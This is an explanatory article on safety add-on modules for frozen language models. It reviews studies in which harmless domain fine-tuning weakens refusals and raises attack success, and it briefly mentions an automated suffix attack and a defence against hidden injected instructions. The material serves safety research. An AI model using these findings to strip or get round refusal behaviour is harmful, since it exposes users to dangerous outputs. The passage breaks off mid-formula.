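# Self-supervised safety add-ons for frozen large language models

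## Why add a safety module instead of retraining the model

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. The companies that build these models usually train them further to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. An organisation that wants a model for one purpose, such as medicine or law, often adapts it again. A self-supervised safety add-on is a set of small trainable modules proposed as a way to make such a specialised model safer. Engineers attach the modules to the finished model without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The modules learn from written rules and ordinary text in the subject area, and do not need examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

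The usual methods of adapting a model to a subject can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training text contains nothing harmful. The proposed safety module is meant to address this problem.

### Blocks, hidden states and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of repeated layers, or blocks. Every block has an attention part, which lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors of the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector on its own. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the two steps for token $i$ in block $l$ as

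$$h_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Each part adds to the vector it receives. The block's output vector, $x_i^{(l+1)}$, is the token's hidden state at that depth. After the last block, the model converts hidden states into probabilities for the next token.

There is good reason to think that changing hidden states can change whether a model refuses. Chhabra and colleagues compute candidate "refusal directions" by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They keep the candidate that works best at both suppressing refusals of harmful prompts when removed and producing refusals of harmless prompts when added. The procedure requires prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless.

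Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. The cheaper course is to freeze the original weights, so that training cannot alter them, and to train a small set of extra weights, an adapter, alongside. The frozen model is then the backbone. The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues set out in *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $h$ the layer then computes

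$$W_0 h + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A h,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adaptation. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank $r$ of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers beside the 16.8 million frozen ones.

An adapter also needs training data. In labelled training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, people supply requests paired with the answers the model should give, such as a request for a bomb recipe paired with a refusal. In self-supervised training, the targets come from the data itself. If the task is to predict the next word of a cardiology textbook, the textbook already contains the answer. Both methods can use the same loss function, which penalizes the model for giving the correct next token a low probability. They differ in what the targets teach, because refusal pairs contain demonstrations of turning down a request, which are mostly absent from a cardiology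 textbook.

### A medical assistant and three requests

Suppose a hospital group deploys a general model with 8 billion parameters as a medical information assistant. The model already refuses most harmful requests. The group has a domain corpus of unlabelled medical textbook chapters, patient leaflets and clinical guidelines. It also has a policy corpus, a manual of rules for the assistant that includes a ban on helping anyone obtain controlled drugs improperly. It has no collection of harmful prompts paired with refusals.

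Three requests make useful tests:

- The metformin question: "What are the common side effects of metformin?" This is an ordinary question about a diabetes medicine, in-domain and harmless.
- The tax question: "Can I deduct my home office from my income tax?" It is harmless too, but off-domain, meaning outside the subject the assistant is there to serve.
- The prescription question: "How can I alter a prescription so that the pharmacist gives me more oxycodone?" The subject is medical and the aim is harmful.

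The assistant should answer the metformin question and refuse the prescription question. The hospital should decide how it handles the tax question. The prescription question is the hardest of the three for any domain-based method, because a filter that only separates medicine from everything else would let it through.

### What domain training does to refusals

The obvious way to build the assistant is to fine-tune the model on medical data with LoRA. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly this approach, giving an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B one pass of LoRA training on harmless medical data. The model's mean refusal rate across seven benchmarks of harmful requests fell by 23.8 points from 80.3%. In a separate case study, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 8,000 patient–doctor consultations. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests,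 fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about synthesising illegal substances. Its score on a medical exam benchmark barely changed (52.5% to 50.6%), so a hospital that checked only medical accuracy would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

Seth and colleagues credit Xiangyu Qi and colleagues with first demonstrating the effect in 2023. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on arithmetic word problems, sentiment classification and code.

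If an organisation adapts the same model several times, the safety losses accumulate. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on medical, then legal, then programming data, with 5,000 examples per domain. Their safety score is the unweighted average of three percentages: refusals on 200 HarmBench prompts, truthfulness on the TruthfulQA questions, and freedom from social bias on the BBQ questions. The table gives the scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including an extension to five domains.

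| After training on | Plain LoRA | LoRA with 10% safety data mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no adaptation) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| + law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| + code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| + finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| + science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Mistral with plain LoRA fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the first three domains. The Llama model finished between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible domain orders, so the order made little difference. Its general knowledge hardly declined, dropping from 46.1 to 44.8 on the MMLU exam benchmark.

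Refusals make up a third of the three-domain score, so even a drop in refusals from 100% to zero would lower it by only 33.3 points. The score fell by 47.8 points, so truthfulness, bias or both must also have worsened considerably.

SafeAnchor, the method in the last column, estimates which directions in the adapter's parameter space matter most for safe answers and largely removes those directions from each domain training step. It performs well, but it relies on 500 prompts with safe responses and another 200 for monitoring. Its success is therefore evidence for using labelled safety data, but little evidence for or against a label-free add-on.

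Arazzi and colleagues report the starkest contrast between adapters trained with and without safety data. They used Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion, Gemma-2 at 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. For each of eight fields, from medicine to physics, they trained ten LoRA adapters on ten different datasets, then trained a safe counterpart of each on the same domain data plus PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Three automatic judges scored the answers to harmful prompts. The attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, averaged 69.8% with the domain-only adapters and 1.4% with the safety-mixed ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the size of the hospital's model, the domain-only rate was 61%, 67% or 90%, depending on the judge, and the safety-mixed rate was at most 0.4% with all three.

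Arazzi and colleagues chose seven pretrained checkpoints that had never learned to refuse, so any refusals had to come from the adapter. The gap between 69.8% and 1.4% therefore measures what domain data fail to supply, rather than safety that the adapters removed. The team also reports 54.1% attack success for domain adapters on an instruction-tuned base, but without the rate for the same base with no adapter, we can't tell whether safety declined. The *SafeTune* and *SafeAnchor* experiments are more relevant to the hospital, because its model does refuse at the outset.

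### How large the loss is

The drop in refusals varies widely. Seth and colleagues tried 16 combinations of model and domain, and refusals fell in 15 of them. Training on mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, while training on code data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. The measured rate depends about as much on the choice of benchmark. For the medical Llama-3.1-8B, they recorded 79.5% refusals on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench. The two benchmarks contain similar requests, but on AdvBench they counted an answer as a refusal only if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. Each result also comes from a single training run.

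Some studies find much less damage. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data, with three random seeds per setting. One model, TinyLlama, complied with every harmful request before any adaptation. In the two that did refuse, attack success rose in 11 of 12 settings, but by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The worst case was Gemma-2 2B on healthcare, where attack success rose from 1.5% to 11.8%.

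An earlier version of that study reported that attack success for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 13% to 70% after legal training, but most of that rise was a scoring error. The scoring script looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. The model had started to write curly ones, so the script counted its refusals as compliance. With the error fixed, attack success rises from 8.5% to 10.2%. Any figure based on keyword matching should therefore be treated with caution, including the 90% from one of the three judges above.

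Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model had to plan a hospital robot's actions in response to 270 harmful instructions. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The medical models may have had little safety to lose, because most were built on Llama models, and every Llama model in the study violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the instructions.

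None of this overturns the 23.8-point drop in *SafeTune*, which comes from a model of the hospital's size and kind. Paramkusham's models are far smaller and were tested only with direct requests, which can make a model look safer than it is. Chhabra and colleagues tested a medically fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat that refused all 100 plain harmful prompts, but an automated attack that searches for text to append to the prompt succeeded 31% of the time. It seems that harmless domain training often weakens refusals, sometimes badly, and that nobody can know by how much without measuring it on the finished system.

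### Why freezing the weights is not enough

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. In the experiments of Seth, Guo, Arazzi and Paramkusham, the backbone stayed frozen, yet refusals still decreased or failed to appear. This can happen because each adapted layer outputs the sum of a frozen term and a trained term, and the model's behaviour depends on that sum. Freezing the weights guarantees only that detaching the adapter restores the original model. While attached, the adapter can still change the model's behaviour, as can any other add-on that alters hidden states.

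A small module is not necessarily harmless. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares fine-tuning on harmless instructions with random weight changes of the same size in every module. The fine-tuning raised an automated measure of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, while two random changes moved it by +0.3 and −0.3. The test was exploratory and used one training run, but it suggests that what the model learns from an update matters more than the update's size. Damage to the model's ordinary abilities does not seem to explain the increase either, since another fine-tune in the same study improved a model's news summaries but still raised the measure by 4.5 points.

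The simpler remedy for an organisation with good safety data is to mix them into the domain training. In the experiments of Arazzi and colleagues, this nearly eliminated harmful answers and lowered accuracy on domain questions by 2.8 points on average. But a model that received 10% safety data in every domain still lost 26.6 points over the first three (middle column of the table above). When Paramkusham mixed in the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, attack success in the two refusing models rose by a further 9.6 points on average. Most of those answers are helpful replies rather than refusals, and an adapter trained on them alone raised attack success on Gemma-2 2B from 1.5% to 24.5%. Mixing therefore requires the right kind of safety data, and the hospital has none.

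### The proposed alternative

The self-supervised add-on is meant for an organisation in that position. Engineers freeze the general model and attach small modules to its blocks, where they can adjust hidden states as these pass through. The modules learn from the domain corpus and the policy corpus with self-supervised objectives, such as predicting the next token or recovering a clean hidden state from a corrupted copy. A further objective moves the hidden states that off-domain inputs produce towards those that in-domain inputs produce, in the hope that the model will then behave as it does on the material its operator knows and has checked. The metformin question should pass through almost unchanged, while the tax question's hidden states should shift towards the region that medical text occupies. Researchers have tested parts of this recipe separately, and the case for the whole rests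 on four claims:

1. The add-on preserves the base model. This is true of the weights by construction. The open question is whether the assistant still answers the metformin question as well, and still refuses as reliably, with the modules switched on.
2. Training needs no labels. That has to cover every step, including the choice of settings and thresholds, since a method that learns from raw text but relies on labelled harmful prompts for tuning still needs those prompts.
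3. The modules bring off-domain hidden states in. One can check this by comparing the two sets of vectors, without looking at a single answer.
4. The system's behaviour becomes safer. This does not follow from the third claim. A tax question with medical-looking hidden states might lead to a refusal, or to confident nonsense. And the prescription question is a medical question from the start, so a map that only draws outside inputs into the domain has no obvious reason to change what happens to it.

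## How a module is attached to a frozen block

The basic part of the add-on is a bottleneck module, a small two-layer network that engineers place after a block of the frozen model. It takes the block's hidden state $h$, which has $d$ numbers, and adds a correction to it:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, s(W_{\text{down}} h).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, of size $r \times d$ with $r$ much smaller than $d$, compresses $h$ to $r$ numbers. The nonlinearity $s$ then acts on each number separately. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. $W_{\text{up}}$, of size $d \times r$, expands the result back to $d$ numbers. The module adds these to $h$ and passes the sum to the next block.

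Each row of $W_{\text{down}}$ measures how far $h$ points in some direction, and the module then pushes $h$ in the direction given by the matching column of $W_{\text{up}}$. With $r = 64$, the module can push a hidden state in at most 64 independent directions. The equation doesn't limit the length of the push, but a designer can add a limit, and some provable guarantees depend on one.

The nonlinearity makes a push conditional, such as on a measurement being above zero. It also prevents engineers from merging the module into the backbone's weights. A LoRA update is a matrix, so they can add it to the frozen weights after training. No single matrix reproduces a nonlinear module, so the module has to run alongside the model whenever the model is used.

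The hospital's 8-billion-parameter model might have 32 blocks and hidden states of width 4,096. With a bottleneck of 64, each matrix has $4{,}096 \times 64 = 262{,}144$ weights, each two-matrix module has 524,288, and the 32 modules together have about 16.8 million. That is 0.2% of the model, and the same number of weights as one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the backbone. Module size grows in proportion to the bottleneck. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) uses a bottleneck of 384 in a 2-billion-parameter model with 28 blocks of width 2,048, and its modules have 44.2 million weights in total, about 2% of the model.

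### Starting from zero

Engineers usually initialize $W_{\text{up}}$ to zero and $W_{\text{down}}$ to small random numbers. The correction is then zero for any $h$, so the model initially gives exactly the same outputs as it did without the add-on.

Only one of the two matrices can start at zero. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to $h'$, that is, how much the loss changes when each component of $h'$ changes. The gradients for the two matrices are

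$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{up}}} = \delta\, s(W_{\text{down}}h)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{down}}} = \big[\,W_{\text{up}}^\top \delta \odot s'(W_{\text{down}}h)\,\big]\, h^\top,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. At the first step the gradient for $W_{\text{down}}$ is zero, because it contains $W_{\text{up}}$. The gradient for $W_{\text{up}}$ is not, so $W_{\text{up}}$ moves away from zero and $W_{\text{down}}$ starts learning at the second step. If both matrices started at zero, $s(0)$ would also be zero for the usual nonlinearities, both gradients would vanish, and the module would never learn anything. *ABBA-Adapters* (2025) derives the same failure for a LoRA variant that multiplies two low-rank updates together: with both output matrices at zero, training fails completely.

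The evidence that starting a module at zero helps in practice is modest. *AdapterTune* (2026), which adds such modules to image-recognition transformers, reports that a zero start reduced the variation between training runs, although small random values scored slightly higher on average in the same comparison. In *Beyond Zero Initialization*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that starting at zero has no theoretical support in LoRA. Starting both LoRA matrices at nonzero values generally did no harm in their experiments, and it made training more tolerant of a badly chosen learning rate.

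Starting from zero is also useful for a safety add-on because the organisation has probably tested the original model. With a zero start, any later change in behaviour comes from training rather than from random initial values.

### Training through frozen blocks

A module after block 5 affects the loss only through blocks 6 to 32, all of which are frozen. It can still learn, because the chain rule carries the gradient backwards through them:

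$$\delta^{(l)} = J_{l+1}^\top\, \delta^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $J_{l+1}$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $l+1$'s output with respect to its input. The frozen weights enter this matrix as constants. Freezing removes only the last step of ordinary training, the optimiser's update to those weights. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) makes the same point about decoder blocks, whose weights stay fixed but whose intermediate layers remain accessible. One of Jeong's memory modules sits in front of the whole model, so its training signal must pass back through every frozen block.

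The backward pass takes memory because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the frozen blocks until it has used them. Freezing therefore saves less memory than the small number of trainable weights suggests. *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on T5-base, a small language model, using the GLUE set of language-understanding tasks.

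| Method | Weights trained | Training memory | Time per run | Mean GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 17.6 GB | 233 ms | 85.2 |
| Bottleneck modules | 1.63% | 13.0 GB | 247 ms | 85.3 |
| LoRA | 1.71% | 12.6 GB | 238 ms | 85.3 |
| Ladder side network | 1.74% | 5.5 GB | 463 ms | 84.1 |

The bottleneck modules needed 74% of the memory of full fine-tuning and made each run about 6% slower.

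### Inside the path, beside it, or as a scaling factor

The side network in the last row of the table runs next to the backbone. It receives copies of the hidden states and never writes back to them, so training needs no gradients from the backbone and uses little memory. However, the side network partly has to wait for the backbone's results, and each run took twice as long as with full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues remove the delay by training the backbone to imitate the side network, which they then discard. This changes some of the backbone's weights, so the result is no longer a frozen model with an add-on.

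A network that only reads hidden states can produce a risk score, adjust the final token probabilities or supply a different answer. Disentangled Safety Adapters, a design tested on frozen models, build on this kind of reading. Such a network could flag the tax question, but it cannot move the backbone's hidden states towards those of medical text, as the proposed map is meant to do.

A module inside the residual path adds a correction that reaches every later block, including the attention layers, so one change at block 5 can affect how the model uses every token it has read.

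When modules sit in every block, switching them on or off requires extra computation. While a model generates text, it stores the vectors that its attention layers computed for earlier tokens (the key-value cache) so that it does not have to compute them again. Switching the modules changes these vectors, so the model has to recompute the cache. *RedVisor* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, avoids this by placing its adapter only at the top block. The cache stays valid, but the adapter can affect only the last stage of the computation.

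Multiplicative scaling adds no branch at all. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, propose a method called GAIN, which gives each component of the vector entering the attention part's output matrix its own learned factor. In matrix form,

$$W_{\text{new}} = S\,W,$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix that starts as the identity, so the model again begins unchanged. Llama-3-8B needs 131,000 factors, 128 times fewer than the weights in the bottleneck modules above. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the values inside the feed-forward parts and needs 590,000. Once training ends, engineers can multiply the factors into the stored weights, and the model runs at its original speed. They then need a separate copy of the original weights if they want to go back.

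GAIN can turn the model's existing features up or down, but it cannot create new ones. Yao and colleagues argue that this is why it causes less forgetting. They prove that scaling by positive factors keeps a matrix's outputs within the space that the original matrix could already reach, whereas LoRA's added term can leave that space. This difference disappears when the original matrix has full rank, because it already reaches every direction and LoRA's term cannot leave that space either.

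Their measurements are more persuasive. They trained five models, with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, on eight text collections one after another. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 6.6% to 12.9% on the earlier collections with GAIN-FFN and rose by 17.9% to 36.1% with LoRA. However, GAIN-FFN learned new collections somewhat less well. On GPT-2 Large, it reduced perplexity on each newly trained collection by an average of 17.9%, compared with 21.4% for LoRA.

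Yao and colleagues extend the conclusion to multiplicative methods in general, including an older one called (IA)³, but the evidence conflicts. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) trained (IA)³ on 1,000 medical exam questions, and the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 89.0% to 62.9%. That was a single run on a different model with a different measure, but the drop is large for a method that, according to Yao and colleagues, can't do much damage.

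A more basic drawback of scaling for a safety map is that it applies the same factors to every input. GAIN could weaken a feature that tax questions use and medical questions don't, but if both use a feature, GAIN could not scale it differently for each.

### Gates

A gate makes the correction depend on the input. It multiplies the module's output by a number $g(x)$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h + g(x)\, W_{\text{up}}\, s(W_{\text{down}} h).$$

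Researchers have mostly used gates to teach a model something new without disturbing what it could already do. Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025), in *Neutral Residues*, wanted to add a language to an English model. Beside each feed-forward part they placed a module of the same type, with a ReLU gate on its output. The modules had about 20% as many weights as the backbone, roughly a hundred times the share in the hospital example. The training text was 90% in the new language and 10% English Wikipedia, and the loss was

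$$\ell = \ell_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{local}}.$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second is the average absolute size of the modules' output on the English text, so training pushes that output towards zero. The table shows prediction error on held-out text (lower is better) after a 1-billion-parameter model learned French.

| Method | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.663 | 1.175 |
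| Full fine-tuning | 0.811 | 0.758 |
| LoRA | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Ungated modules | 0.687 | 0.812 |
| Neutral Residues | 0.668 | 0.793 |

In separate runs on Gemma-2B, one for each of four languages, the average score on English benchmarks fell by at most 1.7 points from 53.2. With LoRA, it fell by 2.0 to 5.0 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the gate, although the method is named after the penalty. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to the gate changed the English error from 0.673 to 0.674 and raised benchmark scores by less than a point in each language. The penalty without a gate did worse on both languages. Signe Talla and colleagues suspect that, without the gate, the module's internal weights all became much the same detector of old versus new text. They also started the modules' input weights at unusually small random values, which lowered the French error from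 0.818 to 0.791 and did not change the English error.

This kind of training requires knowing which collection each text came from, but nobody has to judge whether the text is safe. The hospital could use its domain corpus and some ordinary web text as the two collections.

Hou and Wang's Engram Adapter uses the wording of the input as its signal. During training, hash functions assign each run of two or three tokens to a slot in each of four tables and mark those slots as occupied. Later, a run of tokens activates the module only if all four of its slots are occupied. The module then retrieves learned vectors from the slots, projects them to the width of the hidden state, and scales the result by a learned gate and a fixed factor of 0.2. In Qwen3-4B, it acts at 4 of the 36 blocks and has 154 million weights, most of them in the tables.

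When Hou and Wang trained the module on news and tested it on medical questions, or the reverse, it activated on 26% to 28% of tokens. If the slots filled up independently, a run of tokens that never occurred in training would activate it only about 1.5 times in 10,000, assuming 10,000 distinct runs in the training text. The measured rate is much higher because texts on different subjects share many phrases and the hash functions are not independent. The corrections were still tiny, averaging 0.08% of the length of the hidden state. The gate explains only part of this. Its average value on the activated tokens was about two thirds, and disabling it made the corrections 1.8 times as large, which is still small.

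It's not clear how much the Engram Adapter's selectivity matters. Hou and Wang trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 news items and tested it on 12 legal tasks. Average accuracy was 71.9% before training, 44.7% with LoRA and 72.5% with the adapter. It was 72.1% without the adapter's pattern matching and 71.9% without its gate, so the adapter may be harmless on these tasks mainly because it does so little. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised news classification accuracy from 85.1% to 87.9%, while the better LoRA setting reached 90.2%. The adapter also made text generation about 22% slower per token.

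Average accuracy can also hide changes that would matter for safety. With the news-trained module attached, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 7.6% of the medical questions differently, but its accuracy fell only from 53.65% to 53.60% because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

Tonmoy and colleagues use a stricter design. They started with an embedding model, which turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and added support for audio and thermal images. Each new type of input has its own set of bottleneck modules and a gate that is either open or closed. When the gate is closed, the program returns the frozen block's output before the module's branch runs. Multiplying the branch's output by zero would give nearly the same result, but the extra computation could introduce rounding differences.

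With the modules attached and the gates closed, the outputs for text, images and video were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. The modules also increased the share of thermal images with the right caption among the top ten results, from 22% to about 78%.

These gates open when the software calls the function for audio or for thermal images, regardless of the content. The thermal gate has to work this way because a thermal image in the required format is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The hospital's assistant receives the metformin question and the tax question through the same text box, so its gate would have to classify the subject from the text, and it would sometimes be wrong.

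### What "preserved" can mean

Claims that an add-on preserves the base model can refer to any of three properties.

- **Unchanged weights.** Every method here that leaves the stored weights alone has this property. As with LoRA, it protects the original behaviour only once the add-on is detached.
- **Unchanged output at the start of training.** A zero start provides this for all inputs, but only until the first update that changes the module's output.
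- **Unchanged output for a class of inputs, for good.** This requires a gate that closes completely on those inputs. It then holds however long the training lasts and whatever the module learns.

Among the three gated designs, only the modality-gated modules have the last property by construction. In measurements, Neutral Residues and the Engram Adapter come close to it on average. Hou and Wang prove only that their module changes nothing before training. Even the bit-for-bit guarantee holds only when both runs use the same numerical precision, software and batching, and only for inputs on which the gate is closed.

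### Turning the gate round

In all three designs, the modules are mostly inactive on material the base model already handled and active on the new domain. A safety map should do the reverse, leaving the metformin question alone and acting on the tax question.

Parts of the existing designs could be reversed. The penalty in Neutral Residues could apply to the medical corpus, so that the modules learn to output almost nothing there. A match in the Engram tables could close the gate instead of opening it. But the reversed design would switch the module on for requests unlike anything in the training data, where it has had the least training. Under the current Engram design, such requests match little, so the module stays mostly inactive and the original model answers.

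A reversed gate would also have to work on whole requests. If a quarter of the tokens in an off-domain text match the domain's phrases, a token-by-token gate would keep switching the map off in the middle of the tax question. Matching is more accurate when one score covers the whole prompt. Hou and Wang set a threshold that accepted about 95% of unseen news prompts, and only 0.6% of medical prompts and 0.3% of legal ones passed it. The test may overstate the method's accuracy, because they ended their news prompts with a fixed instruction, which would give those prompts some phrases in common.

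Gates that open on trouble do exist. *CLEAR* (2026) first runs the prompt through the model with its safety adapter off. A small network turns the resulting hidden states into a single value of $g$, which then sets the strength of a LoRA adapter for the whole answer:

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h.$$

The value stays low for benign prompts and rises for harmful ones, but computing it requires the extra pass. *SafeRI* (2026), built for models that take images as well as text, checks for risk before each token. While its gate is closed, the next-token probabilities are exactly those of the frozen backbone. When the detector finds a risk, the gate opens for the next step and stays open for several more.

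Both gates respond to whether a prompt is harmful, whereas the proposed map responds to its subject. *CLEAR* learns to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones using labels from people or other systems, and its adapter learns from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The hospital has neither the labels nor the paired answers. If it trained a gate on subject alone, the gate would close on the prescription question, and the frozen model would refuse or fail to refuse just as it did before.

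## Learning from domain and policy text by prediction

A module's position determines which hidden states it can change, and how it changes them depends on the training objective. The simplest objective that needs no labels is prediction. The model predicts parts of a real text, and the optimiser updates only the modules to reduce the prediction errors.

### One sentence as training data

Write $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $\phi$ for the weights of the modules. For a text of $T$ tokens, the next-token loss is

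$$L_{\text{next}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Suppose one of the hospital's leaflets contains the sentence "Metformin can cause nausea and diarrhoea", and each word is one token. The model then makes five predictions. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Correct next word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
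| Metformin | can | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Metformin can | cause | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Metformin can cause | nausea | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Metformin can cause nausea | and | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Metformin can cause nausea and | diarrhoea | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The average loss is 1.38. To see what training does with it, take the third prediction. The model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

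$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = x_t],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For "nausea" this gives $0.20 - 1 = -0.80$. For a wrong candidate such as "drowsiness", with a probability of 0.05, it gives $+0.05$. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes "nausea" up and every alternative down in proportion to its probability. The signal travels back through the frozen blocks to the modules, which learn to shift hidden states so that the leaflet's wording becomes more likely.

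Masked-token training hides some tokens and asks the model to fill them in:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the rest of the text. If the gap falls on "nausea", the model can use "and diarrhoea" as well as "Metformin can cause". This suits models whose attention runs in both directions, which people mostly use to classify text. The hospital's assistant writes from left to right, so next-token prediction is the natural choice.

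### What adapters gain from domain text

In an early use of masked-token training with a frozen model, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adapter*) placed a bottleneck module in every block of RoBERTa, a small language model. They first trained the modules to predict masked tokens in unlabelled Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They then trained the same modules on reviews of one product type, labelled as positive or negative, and tested them on the other types. Average accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 92.2% without the first step. The first step added only 0.2 points when the domains were 15 languages, which have less in common than the four product types.

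Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, kept the two kinds of training apart. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both frozen, and about 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil-well drilling. One LoRA adapter learned to predict the next token of the unlabelled reports. Another learned from questions with reference answers. After training, they multiplied each adapter by a strength $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1:

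$$W' = W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W.$$

The table gives BERTScore F1, which measures how similar the model's answers are in meaning to the reference answers.

| Adapter | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, full strength | 68.8 | 63.2 |
| Domain, best strength | 71.9 ($\lambda = 0.3$) | 68.5 ($\lambda = 0.4$) |
| Question answering, best strength | 75.7 ($\lambda = 0.7$) | 75.5 ($\lambda = 0.8$) |
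| Both merged, best mix | 74.6 | 76.0 |

At full strength, the domain adapter barely changed Qwen's performance and made Llama's worse. Reducing the strength helped both models, but labelled questions helped more. The best-strength scores are somewhat inflated because Guerra and colleagues chose the strengths and training checkpoints using the test questions. Tuning $\lambda$ this way also requires reference answers, so it is not label-free.

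The small gain from merging the adapters in Llama is hard to interpret. Guerra and colleagues combined the low-rank matrices rather than the finished updates. With $D$ for the domain adapter and $Q$ for the question-answering one, the product is

$$\lambda B_D A_D + (1-\lambda) B_Q A_Q + \sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\,\big(B_D A_Q + B_Q A_D\big).$$

The last two products mix halves of different adapters, and neither training run produced them. At Llama's best setting ($\lambda = 0.2$), they have a weight of 0.4, twice that of the domain adapter.

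### How domain text can weaken instruction following

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant that answers requests. Further prediction training on drilling reports or textbooks can shift the model back towards continuing documents, because such texts contain few requests.

*RE-Adapt* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) measured this with unlabelled news articles from 2020. After an adapter for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B had learned to predict the articles, the share of replies containing the exact reference answer rose from 19% to 22% on questions about that news, but fell from 34% to 22% on unrelated general-knowledge questions. On the unrelated questions, Mistral-7B lost 9 percentage points and Gemma-7B lost none.

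Their remedy treats instruction tuning itself as an adapter. If $\Phi$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\Theta$ for those of the instruction-tuned version, the difference $\Delta = \Theta - \Phi$ contains everything that instruction tuning changed. Fleshman and Van Durme train a domain adapter $\Psi$ on the base model by next-token prediction and then add the two together:

$$\Omega = \Phi + \alpha \Psi + \beta \Delta.$$

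With both strengths at 0.5, Llama-3 scored 27% on the news questions and 34% on the unrelated ones. It learned more from the articles than the directly trained model did, and its general score did not fall.

However, a strength of 0.5 is risky for a safety add-on. Refusals usually come from the same later training as instruction following, so halving $\Delta$ also halves the weight changes that taught the model to refuse. Fleshman and Van Durme tested only question answering, so they did not measure how many refusals would survive.

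Setting $\beta = 1$ avoids the problem. Since $\Phi + \Delta = \Theta$, the formula becomes

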